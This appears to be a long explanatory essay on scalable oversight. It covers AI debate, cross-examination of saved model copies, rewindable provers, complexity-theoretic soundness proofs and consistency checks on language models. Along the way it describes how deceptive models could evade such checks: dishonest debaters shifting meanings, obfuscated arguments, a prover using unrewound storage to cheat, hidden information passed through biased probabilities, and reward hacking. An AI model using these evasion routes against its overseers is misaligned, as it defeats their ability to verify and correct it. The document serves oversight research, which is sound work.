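A suspect who cares only about prison time does better by confessing, whatever the partner does. If both reason this way, each serves five years, although each would have served one year if both had stayed silent.

The provers in a formal proof have no such conflict. They win or lose together, and the verifier's guarantee holds even if they are perfectly loyal to each other. Comparing suspects' stories also works without betrayal. Daniel offered the elders nothing, and each was still trying to support the other when he named his tree. Offering a deal can work even on suspects who have rehearsed every answer, since it doesn't depend on a surprising question, but it fails if they are loyal enough or fear revenge more than prison.

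Honest people usually find it easier than liars to answer an unexpected question consistently, so mismatched answers are some evidence of lying. The calculation in the table, however, is the same whether the suspects are guilty or innocent. An innocent suspect who expects the other to confess can take five years off their sentence by confessing too. A guilty suspect can go free by putting all the blame on a partner who did little. California law therefore does not allow a conviction on an accomplice's testimony without other evidence that connects the defendant with the crime.

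Separation helps the police make the offer because the suspects can neither reassure nor threaten each other, and neither can check what the other has said. In *Frazier v. Cupp* (1969), the Supreme Court allowed the prosecution to use a suspect's confession even though police had falsely told him that his cousin had confessed. The al-Qaeda manual advises prisoners to agree but add nothing if interrogators say that another member has talked.

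An interrogator who tells one suspect what the other has supposedly said can spoil a later comparison of their stories. If the suspect repeats it, the two accounts will match because the interrogator supplied the details. To learn anything from a match, the police must withhold some details from both suspects and check whether each can supply them unprompted.

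## Cross-examining copies of a debater

Someone can save a computer program's state and later question the saved copy, which has no record of the questions asked since. An interrogator cannot do this with a suspect, who may already know where the questions are leading. Debate, a proposed method for supervising AI models, can use such copies to catch a model that changes its answers.

Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed debate in 2018 as a way to train models on questions that people cannot answer themselves. Two copies of a model argue for different answers, a human or a weaker model decides who won, and training rewards the winner. On the podcast AXRP, the researcher Elizabeth Barnes gave the example of two models that recommend different holiday destinations. One objects that the user's passport will not be ready in time for the other's trip. The other replies that faster passport service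 costs less than the more expensive flight to its rival's destination. The judge hears the main considerations without having to research either trip. The method depends on false answers being harder to defend than true ones.

In theory, debate lets a weak judge settle every problem in PSPACE. *Games, Complexity Classes, and Approximation Algorithms* (Feigenbaum, 1998) traces this to a theorem by Chandra and colleagues about two players with unlimited computing power who argue before a polynomial-time referee. The formula game described earlier shows why it holds. The debater who says the first player can force a win chooses that player's moves, the opponent chooses the other player's, and the judge checks whether the final formula is true. Debate of this kind cannot go beyond PSPACE, because a computer could search every possible debate, reusing the memory needed for one transcript.

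### A word that changes its meaning

In late 2019, a team at OpenAI tested debate with people in place of models. In *Writeup*, Barnes, Christiano and colleagues describe debates about short but confusing physics problems. One problem was whether the water level rises, falls or stays the same when a floating ice cube containing a large air bubble melts. One debater honestly defended the right answer, while the other used any means to defend a wrong one. The team wanted judges unfamiliar with the subject to pick the right answer more than 90% of the time, taking at most ten minutes to read the debate and decide.

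Free-form debates did not work reliably, even with able and motivated judges who spent about an hour on them. Dishonest debaters ignored questions, pretended not to understand them, and steered discussion away from the weak parts of their argument. The team therefore made each debater split its argument into a few short claims. The opponent objected to some of them, the next round dealt with a single objection, and the judge decided the whole debate on the narrow claim left at the end.

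But a short claim out of context can have several meanings, and a dishonest debater could pick whichever one suited the current round. Barnes and colleagues illustrate this with prime numbers. The debater claims that there are nine primes up to 20, when there are actually eight. The argument narrows to a second claim, that there are five primes up to 10, when there are actually four: 2, 3, 5 and 7. The debater supports this by saying that there are three primes up to 5 and two "between 5 and 10".

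| "Between 5 and 10" | Primes in this range | False step |
|---|---|---|
| includes 5 | 5 and 7 | adding the two counts, since both include 5 |
| leaves out 5 | 7 | the claim that there are two |

The dishonest debater can say that the range includes 5 if the honest one attacks the count, and that it excludes 5 if the honest one attacks the addition. A single request for clarification would settle this, but in the physics debates, a phrase such as "the displacement due to the iceberg" had more possible meanings than the debaters could sort out in the space they had.

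### Questions to an earlier copy

The remedy is to ask what a statement meant before its speaker knew which part of the argument would come under attack. Barnes told Filan that she had first wanted debaters to write down in advance every claim they might need, but there were far too many. The idea of asking an earlier version instead came from a conversation with Chelsea Voss. Under the team's rules, either debater may use it instead of making an argument:

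1. The debater picks an earlier claim, objection or answer by its opponent and writes a question about it of at most 200 characters.
2. The organisers create a copy of the opponent as it was immediately after writing that text. The copy knows the debate up to that point and nothing later.
3. The copy answers in at most 200 characters.
4. The debater may put the same question to about ten such copies and choose which answer to show the judge. The question and the answer then become part of the transcript.

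In the example, the honest debater asks the copy to define "between 5 and 10" using "less than" and "greater than". The copy does not know whether the count or the addition is in dispute, so it cannot adapt its answer. It says "greater than 5 and at most 10". The honest debater can now challenge the count, and the judge only has to see that 7 is the only prime in that range.

A dishonest debater's copies could answer at random. If each copy gives one of two meanings with equal probability, ten copies will almost certainly contradict one another, and the honest debater can show the judge the contradiction. But being able to choose among ten answers also helps a dishonest debater. An honest opponent who misspeaks 5% of the time has a 40% chance of misspeaking at least once in ten answers, and the dishonest debater can show the judge just that answer.

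Barnes and colleagues found that cross-examination seemed to help in several practical examples, but gave no success rate and did not report reaching the 90% target. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes cross-examination as erasing the opponent's memory of the debate and then asking it to commit to whether a statement is true.

### Teammates in place of copies

Human debaters have no saved copies to question, so the team devised substitutes. In one, whenever an answer surprises the questioner, the opponent commits to an answer and the debaters replay the debate from an earlier point. This requires good faith, since a losing debater could keep going back.

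Another version, which the researchers had not tested, uses two teams of two. One member of each team leaves the room while the others debate. If a debater suspects that its opponent has adapted an answer to what happened later in the debate, it can challenge the answer. The opponent's absent partner then reads the debate only up to the earlier point and answers the same question. The challenger's partner reads the whole debate and both answers, and wins the debate for its team if it correctly guesses which answer came from the absent partner.

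Readers of the proposal pointed out that a blind guess is right half the time, so a team that expects to lose should challenge at once, even if it suspects nothing. A challenge also lets the challenger's partner read everything that has happened, so a debater caught between two conflicting answers could use a challenge to tell the partner which one to support.

One reader suggested asking both members of the opposing team a yes-or-no question and ending the debate if they disagree. But a challenger could choose a question so obscure that two honest people might answer it differently, and a dishonest team could agree to answer yes to every question.

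### Why cross-examination reaches NEXP

Barnes and colleagues connect ambiguity to the PSPACE limit. If a computation uses more memory than the judge can read, a debater can only describe the computation's state vaguely, and many states may fit the description. Saved copies of a debater let it commit to a huge object without writing it down. This raises the power of debate from PSPACE to at least NEXP.

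To prove it, we can use the formula with 2¹⁰⁰ clauses that a small circuit describes, since every NEXP problem can take this form. One debater, the claimant, says some assignment of true and false satisfies every clause, and the other, the challenger, says none does.

1. The claimant makes its claim, and the judge saves a copy of its state.
2. The challenger names the number of one clause.
3. The judge runs the circuit to find the three variables in that clause. It asks ten copies of the claimant for the value of the first variable, ten others for the second, and ten others for the third. Each copy learns the name of one variable and nothing about the clause.
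4. The claimant wins if the ten copies in each group agree and the three values satisfy the clause. Otherwise the challenger wins.

If a satisfying assignment exists, an honest claimant chooses one before the judge saves the copy. All thirty copies answer from that assignment, so the claimant wins no matter which clause the challenger names.

If none exists, consider the answer that a copy is more likely to give for each variable. These answers form an assignment, so they violate at least one clause, and an honest challenger names it. The claimant can then win only if all ten copies in some group give the less likely answer. Each copy does so with probability at most 1/2, so the claimant's chance of winning is at most

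3 · (1/2)¹⁰ = 3/1024,

or about 0.3%. The judge's work is small in both cases, which completes the proof.

The judge also learns when the claim is false, because an honest challenger then wins. Isolated provers can convince a verifier that a satisfying assignment exists, but theorists believe these provers have no general way to prove that no such assignment exists.

*Alignment proposals and complexity classes* notes that results of this kind are lower bounds, so a method may settle more problems than the result shows. Game theorists had already studied players who forget their earlier moves. Feigenbaum, Koller and Shor (1995), in *A Game-Theoretic Classification of Interactive Complexity Classes*, analysed games between two powerful players before a weak referee. They showed that forgetful players can settle every problem that an exponential-time computer could solve with a black box for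 NP. This class of problems contains NEXP.

### An opponent in place of algebra

The proof of MIP = NEXP needs polynomials because, without them, the verifier's random questions would almost never find a single violated clause. In debate, the challenger wants to win and can name that clause.

The triangle game shows the size of the difference. A claimant says that it can colour the triangle's vertices red and blue so that the ends of every edge differ. The challenger names an edge, and the judge asks one copy of the claimant about each end. A claimant that fixes a colour for each vertex always loses, because two vertices must share a colour and the challenger names the edge between them. If each copy tosses a coin instead, the claimant wins half the time, whereas isolated provers win five times out of six. Half is the best the claimant can do, because at least two vertices must share a colour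 that each is given at least half the time, and the answers for the edge between them then differ at most half the time.

If the judge asks seven copies about each end and requires every group to agree, the claimant wins with probability at most 1/128. One debate with fourteen short questions therefore achieves a bound that takes 26 rounds with isolated provers.

*Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) uses an opponent in the same way but without copies. One debater writes out a whole computation, and the other points to one faulty step. For a circuit with a billion gates, the judge reads about 30 bits to find the step and three more to check it. The paper also calls this cross-examination, but the protocol stays within PSPACE because the debater has to write the computation down.

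### Why a human judge rules out the algebra

A debate's judge may be a person, whose judgement nobody can write as a formula. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* therefore treats human judgement as a black box that answers questions. The sum-check protocol doesn't work on such a black box, because it evaluates a formula at field elements such as 7 and 20. A person can judge whether a step in an argument is sound, but not how sound the argument would be if a premise had the truth value 7.

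A theorem about proofs is therefore useful for human judges only if it relativises, so that it survives the addition of such a black box. MIP = NEXP does not. The proof for cross-examination does, because if a clause depends on human judgement, the judge can put that one clause to a person. In general, results that rely on algebra have counterparts that rely on competition:

| Problems to settle | With algebra | With any black box |
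|---|---|---|
| PSPACE | one prover | two competing provers |
| NEXP | two isolated provers, who may collude | two competing provers, each open to questions as a fixed table |
| RE | two entangled provers, who may collude | two competing provers with pointers into a table of any size |

For RE, the table holds the full history of a computation in a grid like the one described earlier. The debaters refer to a cell by a pointer, which they can move to a neighbouring cell. The judge then checks a few neighbouring cells, as in the proof for NEXP. No real computer could do this in general, because even a pointer may need more bits than the computer can store.

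The requirement is a rule of thumb that does not apply if the verifier is a program whose steps anyone can express in algebra. It is also not enough by itself, because the black box represents the limits of human judgement but not those of the debaters.

### What debate assumes about the debaters

Cross-examination requires the debaters to be opponents, which a proof with isolated provers does not. If the claim is false but the challenger helps the claimant by naming a clause that holds, the judge accepts the claim.

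The judge must also assume that at least one debater is completely honest, an assumption that some other proof systems avoid. Barnes and colleagues told their judges to treat any claim on which both debaters agreed as true. They argued that this is safe if honesty is always the best strategy, because well-trained debaters would then be honest. But they worried that rewarding only complete honesty gives a model little help in learning to be somewhat more honest.

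The challenger must also know what the claimant's copies will answer. Suppose that before the judge saves the copy, the claimant secretly picks one of three tables for the triangle, each with a different bad edge. A challenger who cannot predict the choice guesses the bad edge a third of the time, so the claimant wins two debates out of three. For the triangle, the challenger could learn the whole table by questioning a few copies. With 2¹⁰⁰ clauses, the table would be far too large to learn this way, and the claimant would almost always win.

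Barnes and colleagues deal with this by making the debaters two copies of one model, and Barnes told Filan that they would also share activations, the model's internal signals as it works. Sharing only the model would not be enough, because each copy could focus on its own side and learn little about the other's. A dishonest debater also benefits from being predictable to its own copies but unpredictable to its opponent, which is another copy. The team suspected that such a game has no stable solution, and that training could therefore behave strangely.

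### Debaters with limited computing power

The proof for NEXP assumes that both debaters have unlimited computing power. A reader of *Alignment proposals and complexity classes* objected that no physical machine could play such games perfectly, so nothing about the machines people will build follows from the proofs. Another replied that knowing what perfect play would achieve is still useful, since researchers also trust a training method more if it provably works under ideal conditions.

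Brown-Cohen and others designed a debate in 2024 for debaters with realistic computing power. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) describes how it uses copies of the debaters. Human judgements vary, so at each step of a computation the claimant states the probability of a yes judgement. To get a random number that neither can control, each debater then asks a fresh copy of its opponent for a number between 0 and 1. They add the two numbers and keep only the fractional part. The step counts as a yes if the result is at most the stated probability.

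The challenger can stop the debate at any step and dispute the probability, and the judge consults people only then. The number of consultations depends on how sensitive the result is to small errors, and does not grow with the length of the computation. At a sensitivity of 1, the formula requires at least about 20 million judgements.

Holland and colleagues also found that a debater can win honestly and still pursue another aim. It can pass the judge information about an unrelated matter by making its probabilities slightly too high or too low, and the amount it passes can grow with every round.

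### Arguments with a flaw that nobody can find

Limited debaters also face a problem that Barnes and colleagues first called the long computation problem and later called obfuscated arguments. A dishonest debater presents a long argument with a flaw that neither side can locate. The honest debater may know that the conclusion is false but not know which step is wrong.

Barnes gave Filan the example of RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that is the product of two large primes. Nobody is known to have found those primes. Suppose a dishonest debater claims that the number has no prime factors, because it has none below some number X and none above it. At least one of these two claims is false, but to know which one, a debater would need information about the factors. The honest debater could instead use a quick test that shows the number is not prime, but an argument about physics may have no such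 shortcut. If the dishonest debater splits its claim in two ten times and the honest one has to guess each time, the honest one will reach a single flaw in an average of one debate out of 1,024.

Cross-examination does not help, because the dishonest debater does not know where the flaw in its argument is either. Its copies can answer every question consistently. Barnes said that her team had not firmly established how easy such arguments are to make, but she thought they made debate much less powerful than the team had hoped.

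*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) removes the need for the honest side to find the false claim. The prover splits its claim into *q* smaller ones, and the estimator states how likely each is to be true. If the estimator knows that one of ten is false but not which, it can give each a probability of 90%. The prover then has to say which estimate is wrong and in which direction. If the prover cannot tell the claims apart either, it gains little by this. If it hides the flaw again in the next round, the estimator's probability there is off by at most 1/q², or one in a hundred for ten claims.

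An honest estimator therefore needs about as much computing power as its opponent. In return, the theorem requires that an honest prover have an argument whose conclusion holds even if these probabilities change slightly, which excludes some true claims. Guan and Hou, in *When Debate Fails*, carried out the first full trial of the method, training language models on long-text reasoning tasks with checkable answers. They carefully matched the rewards to the theory but still report misaligned incentives.

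### Paying provers who are on the same side

Payments, like rivalry, can give provers a reason to be honest. Chen, McCauley and Singh (2015), in *Rational Proofs with Multiple Provers*, studied isolated provers who cooperate to earn as much as possible. Suppose the provers get 1/2 for saying that a NEXP claim is false. If they say it is true, they must prove it, and they get 1 if the verifier accepts the proof and lose 1 if it rejects. If the claim is true, honest provers earn 1. If it is false, provers who say it is true pass at most a third of the time and earn at most −1/3 on average, so they do better to admit that it is false. The verifier can thus learn whether a claim is true without an honest opponent. Two provers and three messages are enough for everything such systems can do. But the provers must care about the money, and in the most powerful version a wrong answer may reduce their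 payment so little that they would not bother to work out the right one.

### Trials with language models

Published experiments with language models appear to have tested other kinds of debate, and none is known to have tested cross-examination of saved copies. Their results are relevant to the parts that those kinds of debate share with cross-examination, such as the judge and the opponent.

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), debate raised the accuracy of human judges from 41.3% to 57.6%. Hearing one expert argue for a single answer did not help them significantly. In most settings, weaker language models did not see a comparable gain from debate, and it made some of them less accurate. The human judges' accuracy was still far below the 90% that Barnes and colleagues had aimed for, although the tasks were different.

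*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* describes models that learned mathematics from a judge model's verdicts. When a single model trained this way, the judge's scores kept rising, but the share of correct answers soon peaked, then fell. Training by debate reduced this problem.

The theory depends on a capable opponent, but *debate with self play best of n optimization* found no measurable benefit from improving the critic along with the debater proposing answers. On programming, puzzle and formal proof tasks, that debater did about as well against a fixed critic.

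## Rewinding one model instead of isolating two

Cross-examination in debate depends on an honest opponent who points out the faulty step. In *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding*, Guan, Kalai and colleagues (2026) keep the saved copies but do without the opponent. Whoever runs an AI model can rewind it to a saved state before every question. Their method uses this to make the model answer each question without knowing the others.

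### A prover as a function

Guan and colleagues describe a rewindable prover by its next-message function. This function takes the claim *x* and a list of the verifier's messages, in order, and gives the prover's next reply:

reply = P(x; ρ₁, ρ₂, …, ρⱼ).

Restoring the state saved after the first j − 1 messages and then sending ρⱼ is the same as evaluating this function on the whole list. In a rewindable interactive proof, a polynomial-time verifier evaluates the function on any lists it chooses, then accepts or rejects. The soundness error is the highest probability, over all possible functions, that the verifier accepts a false claim.

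To test the triangle claim, the verifier picks one of the three edges at random, asks for the colour of one end, restores the prover and asks for the colour of the other end. The prover's answers form a table of one colour per vertex, so at least one edge has the same colour at both ends, and the prover passes at most 2/3 of the time. Two isolated provers can pass 5/6 of the time in the original game, where half the tests only check that both provers use the same table. A restored prover has only one table, so the verifier can use every test to check an edge, and it needs 12 rounds instead of 26 to bring the chance of passing below 1%.

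This test assumes that the prover cannot tell the first question from the second. A prover with access to a clock that keeps running when the verifier restores the prover's state could answer red the first time and blue the second, and pass every time. Guan and colleagues also require the saved state to include the prover's random numbers. Otherwise an honest prover that chooses at random among several solutions might switch to a different one after a restore, and the verifier would reject a true claim.

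### Why rewinding is as powerful as isolation

Any proof with several isolated provers can become a rewindable proof with the same soundness error. The verifier runs the original proof but labels each message with the number of its intended prover. To send prover *i* a new message, the verifier restores the model to a state where it has received only the earlier messages for prover *i*. An honest model replies as prover *i* would, so the verifier still accepts true claims.

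Now suppose the claim is false and the model cheats with some function P. We can define isolated provers that cheat in the same way:

Pᵢ(ρ₁, …, ρⱼ) = P((i, ρ₁), …, (i, ρⱼ)).

The right-hand side contains no message for any other prover, so these provers count as isolated. They give the same answers as the model, so the model cannot get the claim accepted more often than isolated provers could.

A verifier can therefore check any NEXP statement by questioning one rewindable model, although a single prover that remembers the conversation can establish only statements in PSPACE. The model cannot use the stronger correlations that entanglement or encrypted questions make possible, because an ordinary computer that the verifier restores completely has a fixed answer to each question.

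In the other direction, two isolated provers can simulate a rewindable one, but the test becomes weaker. Suppose the verifier of a rewindable proof makes *q* queries and has soundness error ε. The first prover answers all the queries, and the second answers one of them, chosen at random, as a cross-check, as in the proof of MIP = NEXP.

The second prover's answers form a single function. Let *b* be the probability that the first prover departs from this function on at least one query. The verifier accepts without any departure with probability at most ε, and also at most 1 − b. If there is a departure, the verifier misses it with probability at most 1 − 1/q. The provers therefore pass with probability at most

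min(ε, 1 − b) + b(1 − 1/q).

This is largest when b = 1 − ε, which gives a soundness error of at most

1 − (1 − ε)/q.

For the edge test on the triangle, ε is 2/3 and *q* is 2, so the bound is 1 − (1/3)/2 = 5/6, which equals the value for two isolated provers. The loss grows with the number of queries. If ε is 1/3 and *q* is 100, five runs with a rewindable prover bring the error below 1%, but this conversion to two provers needs 689 runs. Rewinding can therefore save a lot of work, but it does not let the verifier check more statements than isolation does.

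### Why a dishonest model meets the condition

Soundness covers every possible next-message function, including that of a deceptive model. Such a model may have access to the verifier's program and may have prepared a false answer to every possible question. Isolated provers may do the same, and the string *r* in the earlier formula a = f(r, s) stands for their plan. Here the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training), its saved state and its random numbers take the place of *r*. They are the same for every copy, and the verifier's questions to one copy cannot change them for another.

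The copies therefore don't have to be honest, compete or differ from one another, as long as the computer they run on keeps no trace of a question after a restore. If a language model's reply depends only on its random numbers and the text it receives, the verifier can meet this condition by running the model again on the same transcript with a different last question.

Guan and colleagues warn that soundness fails if a cheating prover can use external storage that the verifier does not rewind. In the triangle test, one stored bit is enough to cheat. The model saves the colour it gives for the first vertex, reads it after the restore, and gives the other colour for the second.

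### Human judgement as a black box

The NEXP theorem does not relativise, so it does not cover computations that consult a person. Guan and colleagues give the example of training a model to decide from hundreds of pages of records which laws a company has broken. The model outputs one bit for each law, but an expert would have to read all the records to check it. Guan and colleagues represent such a task as a circuit in which most gates perform ordinary logic and some, called oracle gates, query the expert.

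Barbara, Chiesa and Guan proved that no method can check every computation of this kind with far fewer questions than the computation itself asks. Suppose a computation asks an expert about a million passages of text and outputs "yes" only if the expert approves all of them. The expert would reject one passage, but the model behaves as if the expert had approved it. Everything else the model says is correct, and its answers stay consistent however often the verifier restores it. If the verifier asks the expert about 1,000 random passages, it will miss the bad one 99.9% of the time. In a debate, an honest opponent could point the verifier to that passage.

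*How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) excludes such cases by requiring the computation to be robust. A computation is δ-robust if its output stays the same when up to a fraction δ of the expert's answers are wrong, even if they change later questions. A prover must therefore misreport more than a fraction δ of the answers to reach a wrong output. If the verifier checks *t* answers at random, it misses every false one with probability at most (1 − δ)ᵗ. When δ is 10%, 44 checks reduce this probability to less than 1%.

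Chen, Kalai and Xi consider the condition natural for human judgement, because people make mistakes and a conclusion that depends on a handful of answers means little. They suggest making tasks robust by rephrasing questions or by taking the majority answer from several people. But even if nine experts vote on each of the million passages, five false answers out of nine million can still change the output. The verifier would need to check about 2.7 million judgements to have a 5/6 chance of finding a false one, which is more than asking one expert about every passage. Chen, Kalai and Xi leave open which realistic tasks are robust.

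Their own protocols use a prover that the verifier cannot rewind. In the simplest one, no question to the expert depends on an earlier answer:

1. The prover lists all the questions and answers. An interactive proof that reads only a few entries tests whether the list is close to one that would produce the claimed output.
2. The prover sends the entries that this test needs, and the verifier puts those questions to the expert.
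3. A second interactive proof shows that the computation really would have asked these questions.

If later questions depend on earlier answers, the prover must also send checksums of the list at the start, which prevent it from switching to a different list later. Another version replaces most of this machinery with a cryptographic commitment to the list. The table gives approximate costs, leaving out constants and logarithmic factors, for a circuit with *n* input bits, *m* output bits, depth *D* and ℓ questions to the expert:

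| Protocol | Questions the verifier asks | Verifier's time | What it relies on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chen, Kalai and Xi, independent questions | 1/δ | δℓD + 1/δ + n | robustness |
| Chen, Kalai and Xi, *d* levels of dependent questions | d/δ | d(δℓD + 1/δ + n) | robustness |
| Chen, Kalai and Xi, with a commitment | 1/δ | 1/δ + n | robustness and a secure hash function |
| Guan and colleagues | 1/δ | n + m + 1/δ, after preprocessing | robustness and complete rewinding |

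With a million questions, a depth of 50 and δ = 10%, the term δℓD is five million, so the verifier in the first two protocols still has a lot of work. Chen, Kalai and Xi also give a protocol that needs only one question and no robustness, but it works only if a low-degree polynomial describes all the answers. A database can be written as such a polynomial, but there is no known way to do this for a person's judgement.

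### The main theorem

With rewinding, the verifier's time no longer depends on the size of the circuit, apart from logarithmic factors. It first reads the circuit once, in time roughly proportional to its size, and can reuse this preparation for every later input. For a δ-robust circuit with *S* gates, Guan and colleagues prove the following:

- An honest prover always gets the correct output accepted. A cheating prover gets a wrong one accepted with probability at most 1/3, even if it has unlimited computing power.
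- The verifier puts about 1.8/δ questions to the expert.
- The honest prover's work is proportional to n + m + S, plus a term of roughly 1/δ.
- The number of rounds grows only with the logarithm of n + m + S.

When δ is 10%, the verifier asks 18 questions. Five runs take 90 questions and reduce the soundness error to 0.4%.

The prover runs the computation and records the expert's answers and the value of every gate. It then encodes this record with an error-correcting code, so the encodings of any two different records differ in many places, as with the polynomials in the proof of MIP = NEXP. The prover keeps the encoding, which would be too long for the verifier to read.

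The verifier sends random challenges and reads a few symbols of the encoding to test whether it represents a correct run with the claimed output. Before asking for each symbol, the verifier restores the prover to its state after the encoding was complete but before the later challenges arrived, so the prover cannot adapt the encoding to the challenges or to the other symbols the verifier reads. Finally, the verifier picks some oracle gates at random, recovers the recorded question and answer for each, and asks the expert the same questions.

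The verifier can accept a wrong output in three ways. An invalid record may pass the test, with probability at most 1/12. The verifier may recover a wrong entry from a valid record, also with probability at most 1/12. Or the verifier may check only true answers, with probability at most 1/6. The total probability of accepting a wrong output is therefore at most 1/3.

### The experiment with handwritten digits

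Guan and colleagues tested the overhead of their protocol on MNIST, a standard collection of images of handwritten digits. Irving, Christiano and Amodei had used the same images in a 2018 experiment in which two debaters revealed a few pixels to a judge program. In the new experiment, a similar program replaces the human expert. It predicts the digit from six non-zero pixels of an image and is correct in 59.4% of random cases.

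Each circuit puts many random six-pixel views of one image to this program and outputs whether more than half of its guesses are a given digit. The number of views ranged from 2⁸ to 2²⁶. The protocol ran once per circuit, with a soundness error of 2⁻⁴⁰, or about one in a trillion. The table shows medians over the images, with times as multiples of the time needed to evaluate the circuit directly:

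| Views | Questions the verifier asked | Direct evaluation | Verifier's time | Prover's time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2⁸ = 256 | 76 | 0.064 µs | 6,976 × | 4,809 × |
| 2¹⁴ = 16,384 | 75 | 3.73 µs | 172 × | 237 × |
| 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 | 76 | 238 µs | 3.97 × | 64.8 × |
| 2²⁴ = 16,777,216 | 78 | 3.83 ms | 0.39 × | 59.2 × |
| 2²⁶ = 67,108,864 | 80 | 15.5 ms | 0.12 × | 58.8 × |

The median number of questions stayed between 74 and 80 because it depends on robustness, which was about 0.3 at every size. The verifier became faster than direct evaluation at about seven million views. This comparison favors direct evaluation, which only looked up stored answers at about a quarter of a nanosecond each. If a person needed a minute for each answer, the largest circuit would take 80 minutes to check and about 128 years to evaluate directly.

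But the honest prover needs all 67 million answers. If they come from people, a model would have to predict most of them. The verifier rejects after a single mismatch, so a model that predicts each answer correctly 99% of the time would pass 80 checks only about 45% of the time. The verifier could tolerate a few mismatches if it asked more questions, since a wrong output would require about 30% of the answers to be false.

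Guan and colleagues present the experiment as a proof of concept. They selected 50 images whose smallest circuits gave the right digit and had a robustness of at least 1/8, so the results don't show that typical tasks are robust. The circuits only take a majority vote, which the verifier could estimate without any prover by sampling about as many views itself. The protocol is useful when a computation processes the answers further or uses them to choose later questions, and these circuits do neither. The runs used an honest proving program, not a language model trying to deceive the verifier. The resource estimates leave out saving and restoring the prover, although the verifier restores it before every query, and with a real model each restore would mean copying its state.

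### Rewinding compared with cryptography

Existing systems for checking long computations, such as those in blockchains, mostly use short cryptographic proofs that anyone can check without questioning the prover. Guan and colleagues took one of the fastest, called Flock, and replaced its cryptography with rewinding. Both versions proved that a program had computed the BLAKE3 hash function correctly, a task that doesn't involve asking an expert questions. The rewindable prover was 1.8 to 2.1 times as fast as Flock. On the largest task, it took 10.6 seconds and Flock took 19.8.

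Part of the gain comes from leaving out the hash function that binds Flock's prover to its encoding. Flock must also compute the whole encoding to hash it, while a rewindable prover can finish parts of it only when the verifier asks for them. The rest of the gain comes from a lower security level. Flock is designed for 128 bits of security because a cheating prover can retry in private until it gets favorable random challenges. For a rewindable prover, 40 bits are enough, since it gets only one attempt while the verifier watches.

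Guan and colleagues also question whether it is wise to rely on unproven cryptographic assumptions while AI is putting them under growing scrutiny. In October 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic separately published computer-checked proofs that the Exponential Time Hypothesis is false. The hypothesis is that any algorithm for 3-SAT, the problem of satisfying a formula with three variables per clause, needs time exponential in the number of variables. *A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (Anthropic, 2026) gives a faster algorithm, which an internal Claude model found, and a formal proof in Lean. Later that month, other researchers used these refutations to obtain a faster attack on the elliptic-curve discrete logarithm problem, on which much current encryption depends.

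The refutation has no direct practical use so far. Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that OpenAI's algorithm is no better than exhaustive search on any input with fewer than 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses. But on 5 December, *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (2026) announced that unreleased models had helped the two companies find weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. It said that these weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public and did not affect the new US post-quantum standards.

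Cryptography can do things that rewinding cannot. If the expert digitally signs every answer, a prover cannot misreport any of them without forging a signature, so the computation no longer has to be robust. *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* (Chiesa, Guan and Yıldız, 2026) uses such signatures to also keep the data behind an AI's output secret. *Incrementally Verifiable Oracle Aided Computation* (Goldwasser and Kalai, 2026) uses them for short proofs that the prover can update as a conversation continues and that auditors can check later, whereas rewinding convinces only the party that controls the machine. Without signatures, the second paper's proofs work only for robust computations, and the verifier needs a secret key to hide from the prover which answers it will check.

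## What agreement between separately questioned models shows

Researchers already question language models in sessions that share no memory, but usually with much simpler questions than the theorems require. They ask a model the same question in several sessions and treat disagreement between the answers as a sign of error.

### Asking the same question again

A language model gives every possible next word a probability, and the software picks one at random according to those probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how often it picks unlikely words. If the model has learned the answer to a question, most of the probability should fall on that answer. Otherwise, the probability should spread over several plausible ones, so repeated answers should vary more when the model is wrong.

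Xue, Greenewald and colleagues (2025), in *Verify when Uncertain*, describe the steps that such checks have in common:

1. The model answers a question once at a low temperature. This is the answer to be checked.
2. The model answers the same question several more times at a higher temperature.
3. A smaller program compares every pair of these extra answers and rates from 0 to 1 how far one implies the other, so that different wordings of the same answer count as agreement.
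4. The checker combines the ratings into a score, such as 1 minus their average, and flags the first answer if the score is too high.

Suppose four of five extra answers give the year 1912 and one gives 1915. If each answer is compared with all five, including itself, 17 of the 25 ratings are 1 and the rest are 0, so the score is 1 − 17/25 = 0.32. If all five agreed, the score would be 0.

Manakul and colleagues introduced an early version, SelfCheckGPT, in 2023. That same year, Kuhn and colleagues proposed semantic entropy, which groups the answers by meaning and measures how widely they spread across the groups.

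Agreement helps identify reliable answers. In *Trust but Verify*, Sedoc, Zhang and Foster (2026) asked Claude Sonnet 4.6 each of the 198 graduate-level science questions in the GPQA Diamond benchmark eight times. All eight answers agreed on 72% of the questions. The model was right on 91.5% of these and on about 62% of the others.

Agreement is less useful for choosing an answer. In *Consensus is Not Verification*, Denisov-Blanch, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) asked five open models each question 25 times and took each model's most common answer. On a set of yes-or-no factual questions, this raised one model's accuracy from 74% to 80% but left another's at 70%. They found no consistent gain across four benchmarks.

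Xue and colleagues trained a neural network to extract as much information as possible from the pairwise ratings, and the best existing methods already performed nearly as well. Comparing the model's answers with those of a second model improved the results further, even when the second model was weaker. To save money, they consult the second model only when the first model's answers agree moderately with each other. But if the first model repeats the same wrong answer every time, they accept it without consulting the second.

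### Asking what an answer implies

Instead of repeating a question, an examiner can ask about the explanation that came with the answer. Villa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *Cross-Examiner*, automate this in four steps:

1. The model under examination answers a multiple-choice question and explains its answer.
2. The examiner breaks the question and the explanation into short statements, each with a subject, a relation and an object.
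3. It looks for statements about the answer options and turns them into yes-or-no questions. For each question, it works out which reply would be consistent with what the model has already said.
4. It puts these questions to the model and records an inconsistency if a reply differs from the expected one.

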